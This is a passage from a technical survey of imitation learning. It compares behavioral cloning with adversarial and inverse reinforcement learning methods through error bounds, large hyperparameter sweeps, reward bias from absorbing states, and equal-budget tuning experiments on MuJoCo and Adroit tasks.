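Spencer and colleagues also tested a fault that more data may not fix. If a self-driving car has the driver's previous action as an input, a cloned policy can predict the recorded actions well by repeating the last one, because drivers who are braking usually keep braking. When the policy brakes by mistake, it then keeps braking, so it can have low prediction error and still drive badly. When Spencer and colleagues added the previous action to BC's inputs, its return on Walker fell from 5,349 to 4,451, though the results varied widely.

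### Must errors grow with the square of the horizon?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, gave a more general reason to expect good results from BC. They studied BC with its usual objective, the log-probability of the expert's actions. For a deterministic expert, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, BC's shortfall in return is at most

8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n,

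where n is the number of expert trajectories, R is the largest possible return and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from.

Episode length does not appear in this formula. Suppose R is 1, the learner chooses from a million policies, and δ is 0.05. The logarithm is then about 17.5, and 1,400 demonstrations limit the shortfall to about 0.1, whether episodes last 100 steps or 10,000. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals the number of steps H, and the bound grows in proportion to H, compared with H² in the older analysis.

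The proof works with the whole trajectory at once. If the expert and the clone start in the same state and meet the same random events, they follow the same path until their actions first differ. The chance that they differ at some point is therefore the same whether the expert or the clone is in control. A clone that rarely departs from the expert anywhere along the expert's trajectories will also rarely depart from it when acting alone, and a departure can lower the return by at most R.

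This bound depends on three assumptions:

1. The set of policies contains the expert's policy. If it does not, the remaining error can again grow with the length of the episode, depending on how one measures it.
2. The expert is deterministic. For an expert that chooses at random between actions, the shortfall can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H² again.
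3. The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural-network policies do. If it can follow an unrelated rule at each step, the number of possible policies grows rapidly with H, and the H² returns.

The third assumption removes an apparent conflict with the general bound that Li and colleagues cite. Their analysis of finite-length episodes allows a different policy at every step.

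The result also applies only in a limited way to robot control. The proof for deterministic experts measures error by whether the clone's action is identical to the expert's. With continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, the two will almost always differ slightly. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the exponential growth in error that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for continuous actions.

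Foster and colleagues' experiments were still encouraging for control tasks. They varied the episode length on Walker and the Atari game BeamRider, rescaling the rewards to keep the expert's return constant, and BC's shortfall did not grow with episode length. However, each clone had the same network architecture as its expert, which made the problem realizable by design. The shortfall did grow with length on a language task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences needed a more complex expert and so a larger set of policies.

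Foster and colleagues mainly compare BC with *online* imitation learning, in which the learner can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches. They proved that under the same assumptions, no online method can improve on BC's guarantee for every problem. Unlike online methods, GAIL and most IRL methods cannot consult the expert, though they can practice in the environment. Foster and colleagues note that other researchers have proved a better dependence on episode length for IRL in some settings where the learner knows the dynamics or can interact with the environment.

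### What the 2026 rates add for inverse reinforcement learning

Until recently, the known error bounds were less favorable for IRL than for BC. The IRL bounds shrank as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so a hundred times as many demonstrations reduced them by a factor of 10. The same increase reduces Foster and colleagues' bound for BC by a factor of 100. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved the faster 1/n rate for entropy-regularized IRL when the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

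The guarantees hold when the learner can find the best policy for any candidate reward, which requires access to the environment. The features must also be bounded, different weights must lead to different behavior, and there must be enough demonstrations for the result to apply. No reward in the class has to explain the expert perfectly. If none does, the guarantee is relative to the best reward available.

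When transitions are deterministic, inverse reinforcement learning gives the same answer as maximum-likelihood behavioral cloning restricted to policies that are optimal for some reward in the chosen reward class, even on a finite set of demonstrations. The choice of reward class therefore acts much like weight decay, because it excludes policies that fit the recorded actions but are otherwise implausible. Unlike with weight decay, the learner needs the environment's dynamics to work out which policies to exclude.

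The method with fewer parameters to estimate should need less data. In the simplest case, the error of both behavioral cloning (BC) and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of parameters the method has to estimate and n is the number of demonstrations. Suppose a driver's goals come down to 5 features, such as speed and distance to other cars, while describing the driver's policy directly takes 500 parameters. BC would then need about 100 times as many demonstrations as IRL for the same error. If the policy is simple and no reward in the class explains it, BC is the better choice.

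With random transitions, the two methods can give different answers on finite data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results are also purely theoretical, and their linear rewards and exact optimization differ greatly from the neural-network discriminators in GAIL and its descendants.

### Where copying still fails

*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) includes a small experiment in which the environment keeps pushing the learner off the expert's path. The learner has to descend a tree by always taking the leftmost branch, but at each step it has a 20% chance of taking a random action instead. It gets through five steps without a random action only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). When pushed off the path, it can recover by moving back up the tree.

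The demonstrations come from an expert without the 20% disturbance, so they contain no recoveries. BC could not get back to the expert's path, but an IRL method that also reused the expert's data during reinforcement learning did, and it reached higher returns over five seeds. Weight decay would be unlikely to help BC much here, because nothing in the data shows that going back up is the right response. The test is deliberately unfavorable to BC, though, because an expert with the same disturbance would have demonstrated some recoveries.

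Li and colleagues also found a limit for ValueDICE on the benchmark tasks. They gave ValueDICE and DAC ten trajectories each but kept only every 20th state-action pair. With 1,000-step episodes, this leaves about 500 pairs, half as many as in one complete trajectory. Both methods could practice in the environment, but ValueDICE failed while DAC still worked.

They suspect an optimization problem in ValueDICE, which lacks the *target network* that DAC uses, a slowly updated copy of the value network that keeps the training targets stable. They do not report testing this by adding one to ValueDICE. Whatever the cause, DAC's success shows that an adversarial method can make good use of practice when the demonstrations have gaps.

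Li and colleagues state that they have not shown ValueDICE to be weaker than BC, and they still consider ValueDICE's ideas valuable. They tested BC with weight decay on complete trajectories but did not include BC in the subsampled test, so it remains unclear whether weight decay would also close the gap there.

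## What did 500,000 training runs show about adversarial imitation?

BC matched ValueDICE after Li and colleagues changed its output layer and added a little weight decay. Adversarial methods have dozens more settings, so their scores could depend at least as much on the experimenters' choices. Orsini and colleagues at Google Research measured this by training more than 500,000 agents. They wrote a single program with options for most of the variations proposed in earlier papers, including most of AIRL and DAC. This let them compare two reward functions, for example, in otherwise identical code.

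### Ten tasks and a random search

The study used ten tasks, each pairing an environment with a source of demonstrations. Five are locomotion tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid) with demonstrations from a trained agent. The other five use Adroit, a simulated five-fingered hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Trained agents supplied demonstrations for all three Adroit environments, and a human operator supplied a second set for the door and the hammer.

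Each task had 11 trajectories, which Orsini and colleagues subsampled as Ho and Ermon had, leaving about 550 state-action pairs for a locomotion task.

The team began with a wide sweep of 57 hyperparameters. They sampled 12,083 configurations, choosing each hyperparameter's value independently and at random from a short list, and trained each configuration on all ten tasks, for a total of 120,830 agents. They then removed the values that had clearly performed worse and ran a main sweep of 43 hyperparameters, with 25,334 configurations and 253,340 agents. Most of their conclusions come from this second sweep. They trained another 79,910 agents in a sweep on compute use, and the rest in smaller experiments.

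### Scoring by the best of 13 tries

To score one configuration on one task, Orsini and colleagues trained an agent, tested it for 50 episodes at each of 10 points during training, and averaged the true returns. This average approximates the area under the learning curve, so it favors fast learners. An agent that scores 0 for the first half of training and matches the expert for the second half gets about half the expert's score.

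To judge a single setting, such as weight decay on the discriminator, they reported the 95th percentile of scores across all configurations that used it. The main sweep had eight regularization options, so each appeared in about 3,200 configurations, about 160 of which scored above the 95th percentile.

The study uses the 95th percentile because it corresponds to a realistic amount of tuning. The best of 13 random configurations exceeds it about half the time, since the chance that all 13 fall below it is 0.95¹³, or about 0.51. An average over all configurations would mostly reflect bad ones, while the maximum would reflect a search that few laboratories could afford.

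Because each configuration trained only one agent per task, some of the high scores probably reflect a lucky seed as well as good settings.

The table gives normalized scores averaged over training.

| Task | Wide sweep, 95th percentile | Main sweep, 95th percentile | Main sweep, 99th percentile | Main sweep, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.05 |
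| Walker | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Ant | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Humanoid | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Pen, trained agent | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 1.09 |
| Door, trained agent | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Hammer, trained agent | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| Door, human | 0.24 | 0.56 | 1.04 | 2.08 |
| Hammer, human | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 3.42 |

On Hopper, 13 tries from the main sweep are typically enough to approach the best score found. On Humanoid, 13 tries typically reach 0.53, while the 99th percentile, which takes about 69 tries, is 0.79. Some of this gap comes from slow learning, since the 95th percentile on Humanoid was 0.87 at the end of training.

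The range of hyperparameter values searched mattered as well as the number of tries. On Ant, the typical result of 13 tries rose from 0.31 to 0.72 after the team removed poor values from that range. A researcher who already knows which values are sensible has done part of the tuning before the first try.

In the two rows with human data, a score of 1 instead means matching the human operator, whose returns were much lower than those of the trained agents. On the hammer task, matching the human would score only 0.26 on the scale used for the trained agent's demonstrations, which is why the best score with human data could reach 3.42.

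### Input scaling, algorithms and pretraining

*Observation normalization* often had a much larger effect than the choice of reward function or reinforcement learning algorithm. It rescales each number in the state so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1:

normalized value = (value − mean) / standard deviation.

The mean and standard deviation used for normalization can come from the demonstrations, in which case they stay fixed, or from all the states the learner has visited so far. Orsini and colleagues found that normalization could significantly improve or reduce performance depending on the environment, and that neither version was always better.

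They do not explain this pattern, but the formula suggests a possible reason. If the expert's torso angle varies by only 0.01 radians, a beginner that leans over by 0.5 radians produces an input of 50. The discriminator can identify the beginner from that number alone, and its reward may give little guidance about anything else. Without normalization, though, quantities with large values, such as joint velocities, can mask those with small values.

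Input normalization is separate from reward learning, and BC can use it too. If a paper normalizes inputs for its adversarial method but not for its BC baseline, or picks the best normalization for only one of them, the performance gap between them partly reflects input scaling.

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mainly affected how many environment steps training needed. PPO, which learns only from recent steps, needed many more than the *off-policy* algorithms SAC, TD3 and D4PG, which also learn from stored steps collected by earlier versions of the policy. Those three performed about equally well. The discount on later rewards was among the most important hyperparameters, and values between 0.97 and 0.99 worked on every task. Larger *critics*, the networks that estimate future reward, also helped significantly, while the size of the policy network made little difference.

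Orsini and colleagues also tried training the policy by BC before adversarial training. The cloned policy was much better than a random one, but in most environments the final gain was very small. The discriminator and critic still started from random weights, so the first updates pushed the policy in arbitrary directions and usually spoiled it quickly.

This result is weak evidence of how good BC is by itself. The team used one fixed pretraining setup of 100,000 steps on squared error, with batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.0001. With about 550 pairs, that is roughly 46,000 passes over the data. They list no weight decay or early stopping for this stage, so the cloned policy may have overfitted.

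Mixing expert data into the reinforcement learning updates brought only very minor gains. On Humanoid, even one expert step for every 256 of the agent's own significantly hurt performance. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the discriminator overfits to the demonstrations and gives expert steps rewards that are too high. Wu and Choudhury got good results from reusing expert data in a similar way, but on a small tree problem designed to make recovery difficult.

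### Regularizers and the discriminator's learning rate

Overfitting is a problem for discriminators in general. With only a few hundred expert pairs, a discriminator can memorize them and output a value near 1 for those pairs and near 0 for everything else. A policy that gets slightly closer to the expert then earns almost no extra reward, so it has little to learn from.

Researchers had developed several remedies for this, mostly for the networks that generate images by a similar adversarial procedure. The *gradient penalty* adds a term to the discriminator's loss,

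λ(‖∇D‖ − k)²,

where ‖∇D‖ measures how steeply the output changes at a point between an expert pair and a learner pair, k is the target steepness (usually 0 or 1), and λ is the strength of the penalty. *Spectral normalization* rescales each layer's weights so that the layer cannot magnify the difference between two inputs. Orsini and colleagues compared these with two ordinary tools from supervised learning: weight decay and *dropout*, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step.

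Spectral normalization was the best discriminator regularizer overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay did about equally well, only slightly behind it. The results for dropout and weight decay surprised the team, who had not seen either used on a discriminator in adversarial imitation. Both worked best at unusual strengths. Dropout did best when it removed 50% of the inputs and 75% of the hidden units, and the best weight decay coefficient was 10, far above the values common in supervised learning. Someone who tried weight decay at a conventional strength could easily have concluded that it does not help.

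Regularization also interacted with the discriminator's learning rate. With no regularizer, the best rate was 0.000001, at least 100 times smaller than the best rate for the reinforcement learning agent. With spectral normalization, the gradient penalty, dropout or weight decay, the learning rate made little difference. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low rate is itself a form of regularization, since a network that changes this slowly is less able to memorize the data.

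Hyperparameters *interact* when the best value of one depends on the value of another, as it does here. Testing them one at a time can then give the wrong answer. An experimenter who fixes the discriminator's learning rate at 0.0003 and switches the regularizer off will see performance fall and may conclude that adversarial imitation needs a regularizer. With a learning rate of 0.000001, performance falls much less. The team also found that the regularizer interacts with observation normalization, and that this interaction was strong on Ant.

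To check their conclusions, they combined the best value of each hyperparameter from the main sweep and ran that configuration with each regularizer, using 30 seeds. They let the discriminator's learning rate and the normalization vary by regularizer and environment because these settings interacted with both. Agents performed excellently without a regularizer on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, but regularization mattered on Humanoid and the hand tasks.

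### Is a gradient penalty necessary?

This contradicts *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020), which concluded that the gradient penalty is both necessary and sufficient for near-expert performance when an adversarial method learns off-policy. "Lipschitzness" here means a limit on how fast the discriminator's output can change as its input changes.

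They argue that a discriminator without this limit produces narrow peaks of reward around the expert's data. Off-policy algorithms train the critic partly on its own predictions, so a peak in the reward creates a peak in the estimated future reward, and the policy overfits to it. Their experiments used 10 demonstrations, subsampled as in Ho and Ermon's work. Agents collected hardly any reward without the penalty but came close to the expert with it.

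Blondé and colleagues used one base configuration for these comparisons, with a discriminator learning rate of 0.0005. That is 500 times the rate that Orsini and colleagues found best without a regularizer, and above the highest rate in their sweep. Blondé and colleagues therefore tested removing the penalty at a learning rate where it was especially likely to be needed. Repeating the experiment with five base seeds cannot reveal this kind of error, because every run uses the same learning rate.

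The learning rate may not account for the whole disagreement. Blondé and colleagues also tried spectral normalization in place of the gradient penalty, and it improved performance only slightly. In the larger study, spectral normalization was the best regularizer and worked at a range of learning rates. The two groups used different networks, reinforcement learning settings and demonstrations, and nobody has isolated which of these differences matters.

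In a later revision, Blondé and colleagues replied that the two sets of results are complementary. They argue that dropout and weight decay also make a network's output smoother, even though neither controls its steepness directly. This reasonably explains why ordinary regularizers work, but not why some agents succeeded with no explicit regularizer. A slowly trained discriminator may also stay smooth. If so, the results would be consistent with the idea that the discriminator must be smooth, but would still contradict the claim that a gradient penalty is necessary.

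Their own experiments also limit the claim. When they ran GAIL on-policy, using only data from the current policy, agents reached peak performance without the penalty, and did so sooner than with it on Ant and HalfCheetah.

### How a reward can pay for survival

A separate problem is that GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), is always positive, so each additional step adds to the total whatever the agent does. If the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 everywhere, a robot that falls after 50 steps collects about 35 (50 × 0.69), while one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects about 693.

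With ln D, which is always negative, the totals become −35 and −693, and the agent does best by falling as soon as possible. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so the reward is mostly negative and can also encourage the agent to end the episode.

Kostrikov and colleagues call this *reward bias* and show that a positive reward can lead an agent away from the expert's behavior even with a perfect discriminator. In their example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. A learner takes the same path but returns from state 2 to state 1 once before reaching the goal.

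The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, so the discriminator outputs 0.5 for it and the reward is 0.69. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the learner's, which gives an output of 2/3 and a reward of 1.10. The step back never appears in the expert's data and earns 0. With a discount of 0.99, the totals are:

- expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
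- learner with the detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The detour pays better than perfect imitation because the learner collects the reward for the first move twice.

The cause is that most programs silently assign a reward of zero to everything after the end of an episode. Zero is a bad outcome if further steps would have earned something positive, and a good one if they would have earned something negative. For DAC, Kostrikov and colleagues made this value something the discriminator learns:

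1. When an episode ends for a reason other than the time limit, such as a fall, the program adds a step into an *absorbing state*, which the agent can never leave.
2. One extra number in the state marks it, and all the other numbers are zero.
3. The discriminator trains on these steps like any others, so the absorbing state gets a learned reward.

An expert on Hopper stays upright until the time limit and never enters the absorbing state. Only the learner enters it, by falling, so the discriminator learns to give falling a low reward. In a task where the expert finishes quickly, the demonstrations include the absorbing state, so finishing quickly earns a high reward.

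Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm, using 600 human demonstrations. One task was to reach a block in as few steps as possible. The agent failed completely with the always-positive reward and no absorbing states, while DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

Orsini and colleagues found the same bias in the opposite direction. In five of their tasks (Hopper, Walker, Ant, Humanoid and the pen), episodes can end early, and longer episodes usually mean better behavior. On these tasks, −ln(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards without absorbing states. Adding absorbing states removed that advantage, and AIRL's reward then did best on every task with demonstrations from a trained agent. They conclude that much of the learning had come from the bias rather than from imitation.

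Blondé and colleagues disagree in part. They used absorbing states in their main experiments and still found that the always-positive reward did far better than AIRL's. The gap was smaller on HalfCheetah, their only task in which episodes cannot end early, so the always-positive reward may still have benefited from rewarding survival.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to propose new formulas for turning the discriminator's output into a reward, based on how well earlier ones performed.

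### How much of GAIL's lead could be survival?

Reward bias helps an adversarial method on the kind of task where BC looks worst, in which a fall ends the episode. A cloned policy can end the episode with one early mistake, while a positive reward gives the adversarial agent an incentive not to fall.

The size of this effect can be estimated for Hopper. Kostrikov and colleagues got a return of around 1,000 from a constant reward, which is a normalized score of about 0.28 on Ho and Ermon's scale. BC got the same score with 11 trajectories. An agent that learned only to stay upright would therefore have matched BC trained on 11 trajectories in that comparison, and beaten BC trained on four.

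But GAIL matched the expert in both cases, so survival alone explains less than a third of its score. HalfCheetah is even clearer evidence that GAIL learned from the demonstrations. Its episodes have a fixed length, so survival earns no reward, and GAIL still matched the expert with only four trajectories.

### Human demonstrations change the ranking

Most of the evidence on adversarial imitation comes from demonstrations by trained agents. Orsini and colleagues had human demonstrations for only two tasks, the door and the hammer, but several of their conclusions changed on those tasks. The best reward function was AIRL's with demonstrations from trained agents and −ln(1 − D) with human ones. Smaller discriminators, lower discriminator learning rates and more regularization also worked better with human demonstrations.

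Reward bias cannot explain the change, because the agent's episodes on these two tasks always last 200 steps. The team instead points to the human operator's behavior. People pause to think, so the same state can lead to either a movement or no movement. The operator could also stop when the task seemed finished, and some demonstrations last longer than 200 steps. The agent must run for exactly 200 steps, so it may be unable to match the demonstrations perfectly.

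The two rewards penalize such mismatches differently. With a perfect discriminator, AIRL's reward minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy to the expert, which is infinite if the policy visits any state that the expert never visits. GAIL's reward minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. If a policy spends 10% of its time in states the expert never visits and otherwise matches the expert, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.04. When an exact match is impossible, a method that penalizes small differences only lightly has an advantage.

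The best input for the discriminator also depended on the source of the demonstrations. Including actions as well as states helped on most tasks with demonstrations from trained agents, but hurt with human data. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the agent has to make the human's movements at a different speed, so its actions differ even when it passes through the same positions.

Two tasks are too few to support a general rule about human data, and some of the hammer demonstrations had such low returns that the team suspects they were failures. The results are still a reason for caution about rankings based only on demonstrations from trained agents, including rankings of BC against adversarial methods. Pauses and inconsistent choices in human demonstrations could hurt BC too, particularly if it is trained with squared error, which tends to average two different actions into one that no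 demonstrator took.

### What the sweep implies for comparisons with BC

Orsini and colleagues did not compare adversarial imitation with BC. They used BC only as the optional pretraining stage, and they report no score for a policy trained with BC alone, in either the main text or the appendices. Their main measure would also suit such a comparison poorly, because it rewards fast learning in the environment, and BC does not learn there.

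The runs showed that results for the reward-learning side can vary widely with the configuration, which can mislead a comparison in either direction. In the wide sweep, 90% of configurations finished training on Humanoid with a score of 0.06 or less, while the best finished at 1.02. A researcher who chose poor settings for an adversarial method could find that it loses to almost any BC policy, while another who searched longer could report that the same method matches the expert.

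The study also makes it harder to keep later comparisons fair. Orsini and colleagues released their code and raw results, and recommended a value for nearly every hyperparameter. An experimenter who uses those values can truthfully report that they did not tune the adversarial method, even though the values came from a search over more than 250,000 agents. A BC baseline with default settings has not had comparable tuning.

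## Who wins when every method gets the same tuning budget?

A simple remedy for uneven tuning is to give every method the same number of tries. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank did this twice and reached opposite conclusions. In August 2021, they posted a comparison in which they recommended non-adversarial methods. In September 2023, they replaced it with new experiments under the same title, and GAIL, an adversarial method, came first. Both versions are still in circulation, so people can cite the same paper for either conclusion.

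### One title, two results

In the 2021 version, each method had 20 tuning evaluations and the final results came from five seeds. BC outscored GAIL by 629 to 421 on Ant and by 1,006 to 13 on Hopper, where GAIL had learned almost nothing.

For the 2023 version, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank gave each method 30 trials of *Bayesian optimization*, a search that uses the results so far to choose the next configuration, and then trained each method's best configuration with ten seeds. The table gives the returns, averaged over the middle half of the runs, with BC first and GAIL second.

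| Task | 5 trajectories | 10 trajectories | 25 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 588 / 5,439 | 2,179 / 5,368 | 4,698 / 5,558 |
| HalfCheetah | 52 / 11,239 | 184 / 11,571 | 5,551 / 11,392 |
| Hopper | 701 / 3,518 | 1,139 / 3,581 | 3,272 / 3,468 |
| Walker | 909 / 5,110 | 4,688 / 5,042 | 4,956 / 5,056 |

GAIL's scores hardly change from left to right because five trajectories were already enough. BC needed more trajectories. With 25, it reached 98% of GAIL's return on Walker, 94% on Hopper and 85% on Ant, but only 49% on HalfCheetah. The Hopper difference is within the margin of error, since the 95% intervals are about ±369 for BC and ±299 for GAIL.

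Another method in the study, primal Wasserstein imitation learning (PWIL), helps to explain GAIL's lead over BC. PWIL has no discriminator and rewards the agent according to how closely its steps can be paired with steps in the demonstrations. With five trajectories, it scored 3,168 on Ant, 10,776 on HalfCheetah, 3,530 on Hopper and 3,679 on Walker, far above BC on all four. The advantage over BC with scarce data therefore does not depend on adversarial training. Most of that advantage came from a different reward combined with a million steps of practice.

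The second method, AdRIL, uses a fixed formula that gives positive rewards to the expert's steps and negative rewards to the agent's older steps. With 25 trajectories, it closely matched GAIL. With five trajectories, it scored highest of any method on Hopper but scored only 37 on HalfCheetah and 169 on Walker, below BC on both. So training on a constructed reward does not guarantee a higher score than BC, even with equal tuning.

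### Why the reversal has no single explanation

Almost everything about the experiment changed between the two versions.

| | 2021 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | PyBullet | MuJoCo |
| Demonstrations | medium quality | expert quality |
| Subsampling | every 20th pair | none |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | PPO | SAC |
| Tuning trials per method | 20 | 30 |
| Best settings | listed separately for each task | one configuration for all four tasks |
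| Seeds | 5 | 10 |
| Outcome | recommends non-adversarial methods | GAIL best overall |

The returns can't be compared across columns because PyBullet and MuJoCo use different robots and reward scales. BC's returns on Ant, 629 in 2021 and 588 in 2023, are similar only by coincidence.

Subsampling cannot be the main reason for the reversal, because dropping it should have helped BC. BC fell behind anyway, so other changes must have helped GAIL more or hurt BC.

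The switch from PPO to SAC is the most plausible of these. It could not improve BC, which uses no reinforcement learning, but GAIL depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm to train its policy. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank cautioned in 2021 that their PPO was weak, and Orsini and colleagues found that PPO needs many more environment steps than SAC.

The same switch seems to have badly hurt three other methods. In 2023, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank adapted DRIL, GMMIL and RED, all non-adversarial reward learners, to work with SAC. All three performed poorly despite considerable tuning and extra regularization, although the original on-policy forms had been tuned successfully in an early version of the same code. The clearest case is DRIL, which trains an ensemble of BC policies and rewards the agent for staying where they agree. With 25 trajectories, it scored 9 on Hopper, where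 plain BC scored 3,272.

Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm could therefore reverse a recommendation between adversarial and non-adversarial methods without changing how they infer rewards. This is still a hypothesis, because the simulator and the demonstrations changed at the same time. Testing every combination of the first six rows in the table would take 64 experiments, each with its own tuning. Changing one row at a time would take six experiments, but nobody has published them.

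### Are 30 trials worth the same to every method?

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says each algorithm should have "a comparable opportunity to perform well", which need not mean identical settings. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a methods guide, treats testing an equal number of settings as the minimum and adds that no precise procedure makes an experiment perfectly fair. The 2023 comparison meets that minimum, but 30 trials can still help one method more than another in several ways.

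Giving every method the same number of trials tends to favor simple methods, because methods with more hyperparameters have a larger space to search. The methods had between 7 and 18 hyperparameters to tune. Suppose that a method works only if each of its critical settings falls in the best third of its range. With two critical settings, a random configuration works one time in nine, and 30 random trials have a 97% chance of finding one that works. With five, a random configuration works one time in 243, and the chance drops to 12%. Bayesian optimization improves on random search, but its search also gets harder with more settings. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) documents a trend for leading algorithms to have more hyperparameters than the ones they replace, so this problem matters more over time.

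By this argument, the 2023 budget should have put GAIL at a disadvantage, because it had the most options to search. But more was also known in advance about how to tune GAIL than about any other method. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank took many of the options in their search from Orsini and colleagues, whose sweeps had already shown which ones tend to work. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank acknowledge this and say it makes GAIL's strong performance unsurprising.

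Whether it is unfair for GAIL to benefit from published hyperparameter ranges depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer choosing a method in 2023 could use those ranges, so it makes sense to include their benefit. A researcher who wants to know whether adversarial imitation is a better idea than behavioral cloning (BC) would have to give BC a comparable history of tuning or remove the benefit of GAIL's.

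The search for GAIL also covered related methods. It could replace GAIL's reward with AIRL's or a third one, add AIRL's shaping terms, choose among three discriminator losses, and turn on a gradient penalty or spectral normalization. The results labeled "GAIL" come from whichever combination scored best. BC had one policy architecture, the same as SAC's, and no comparable choice, such as whether to predict one action or several at once.

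GAIL trials also used more resources than BC trials. Each GAIL trial took a million environment steps on each of four tasks, so 30 trials took 120 million steps for each number of trajectories. BC needed no environment steps for training. With the same compute, or the same wear on a physical robot, BC could have had many more trials.

The number of trials tells readers little about how well a method was tuned unless they also know the search procedure. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) reports that automated search tools, with less than a twelfth of the budget, matched or beat hand tuning by grid search. If one group searches by hand and another uses such a tool, their methods are not equally well tuned after 30 trials each. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank avoided this problem by using the same tool for every method.

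### One configuration for four tasks

Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2023) required each method to use a single configuration on all four tasks for a given number of trajectories. Their search scored each configuration by its lowest return on any task. They note that the resulting settings are not the best for individual tasks.

Whether experimenters tune for each task separately or require one configuration for all tasks can change which method wins. Suppose method A scores 0.9 on the first task and 0.2 on the second with one configuration, 0.2 and 0.9 with another, and 0.5 on both with a compromise. Method B scores 0.7 on both tasks with its best configuration. If experimenters tune for each task, A wins by 0.9 to 0.7. If they require one configuration and judge it by its lowest score, B wins by 0.7 to 0.5. Both results are correct, but the first measures how well a method can perform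 when tuned for each task, and the second measures how well it performs without that retuning.

There is a good argument for the stricter rule of choosing one setting for all environments. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeatedly tuned the step size of DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When the step size was tuned separately for each environment, the selected value varied widely between repetitions, which makes it a poor basis for a comparison. It varied much less when one value was chosen for all environments. But some environments responded to the step size in nearly opposite ways, so any single value was a bad choice for some of them.

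The rule may explain part of BC's weak result on HalfCheetah. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank describe the score as the minimum of the four returns and do not mention rescaling them. If they used raw returns, raising HalfCheetah's return beyond about 3,600 would not have improved the score, because no method scored much above that on Hopper. With 25 trajectories, for example, BC's lowest return was 3,272, on Hopper, so doubling its HalfCheetah return of 5,551 would not have raised its score.

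This cannot explain the results with fewer trajectories, where HalfCheetah was BC's lowest score and the search was therefore optimizing it directly. The final return was still only 52 with five trajectories and 184 with ten. Those returns are surprisingly low, given that Li and colleagues' BC had come close to the expert with one complete trajectory, and Hussenot and colleagues' with 11. The studies used different experts and networks, so their scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that 30 trials under a shared configuration failed to find BC settings as good as those the other researchers had found.

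Luck probably also affected the choice of settings. The 2023 paper reports 2,880 agents, which equals 6 methods × 3 numbers of trajectories × 4 tasks × (30 trials + 10 final seeds) and implies that each trial trained only one agent per task. Testing the chosen configuration on ten new seeds gives a fair estimate of its performance, but it cannot correct a choice based on one lucky run.

The gap is much smaller in the *Benchmark Summary* from `imitation`, an open-source library of imitation algorithms. The benchmark covers five simulated control tasks with ten runs each, and the normalized scores below are averaged over those runs.

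| Task | BC | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Swimmer | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Walker | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

The mean over the five tasks is 0.93 for BC, 0.94 for GAIL and 0.79 for AIRL. The summary gives no tuning budget, so this is not an equal-budget test, and some of its statistics look wrong. The 95% interval for GAIL's interquartile mean, for example, runs from 0.965 to 0.970, which excludes the estimate itself, 0.957. Still, GAIL's lead of 0.01 over BC differs greatly from the 2023 results with five trajectories. The gap between GAIL and AIRL, two adversarial methods in the same library, is also much larger than the gap between GAIL and BC.

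### What happens with 200 trials each?

Thirty trials may be too few. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 trials for nearly every combination of algorithm and dataset. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, which took almost a million GPU-hours.

JumpStart can show how good BC becomes with thorough tuning and how much a ranking depends on the tuning budget. It cannot show whether BC or reward learning performs better, because none of its ten algorithms infers a reward. All ten learn from a fixed dataset without practicing in the environment. Some are imitation methods, including BC, and the others are mostly *offline reinforcement learning* methods, which use the true rewards recorded in the data.

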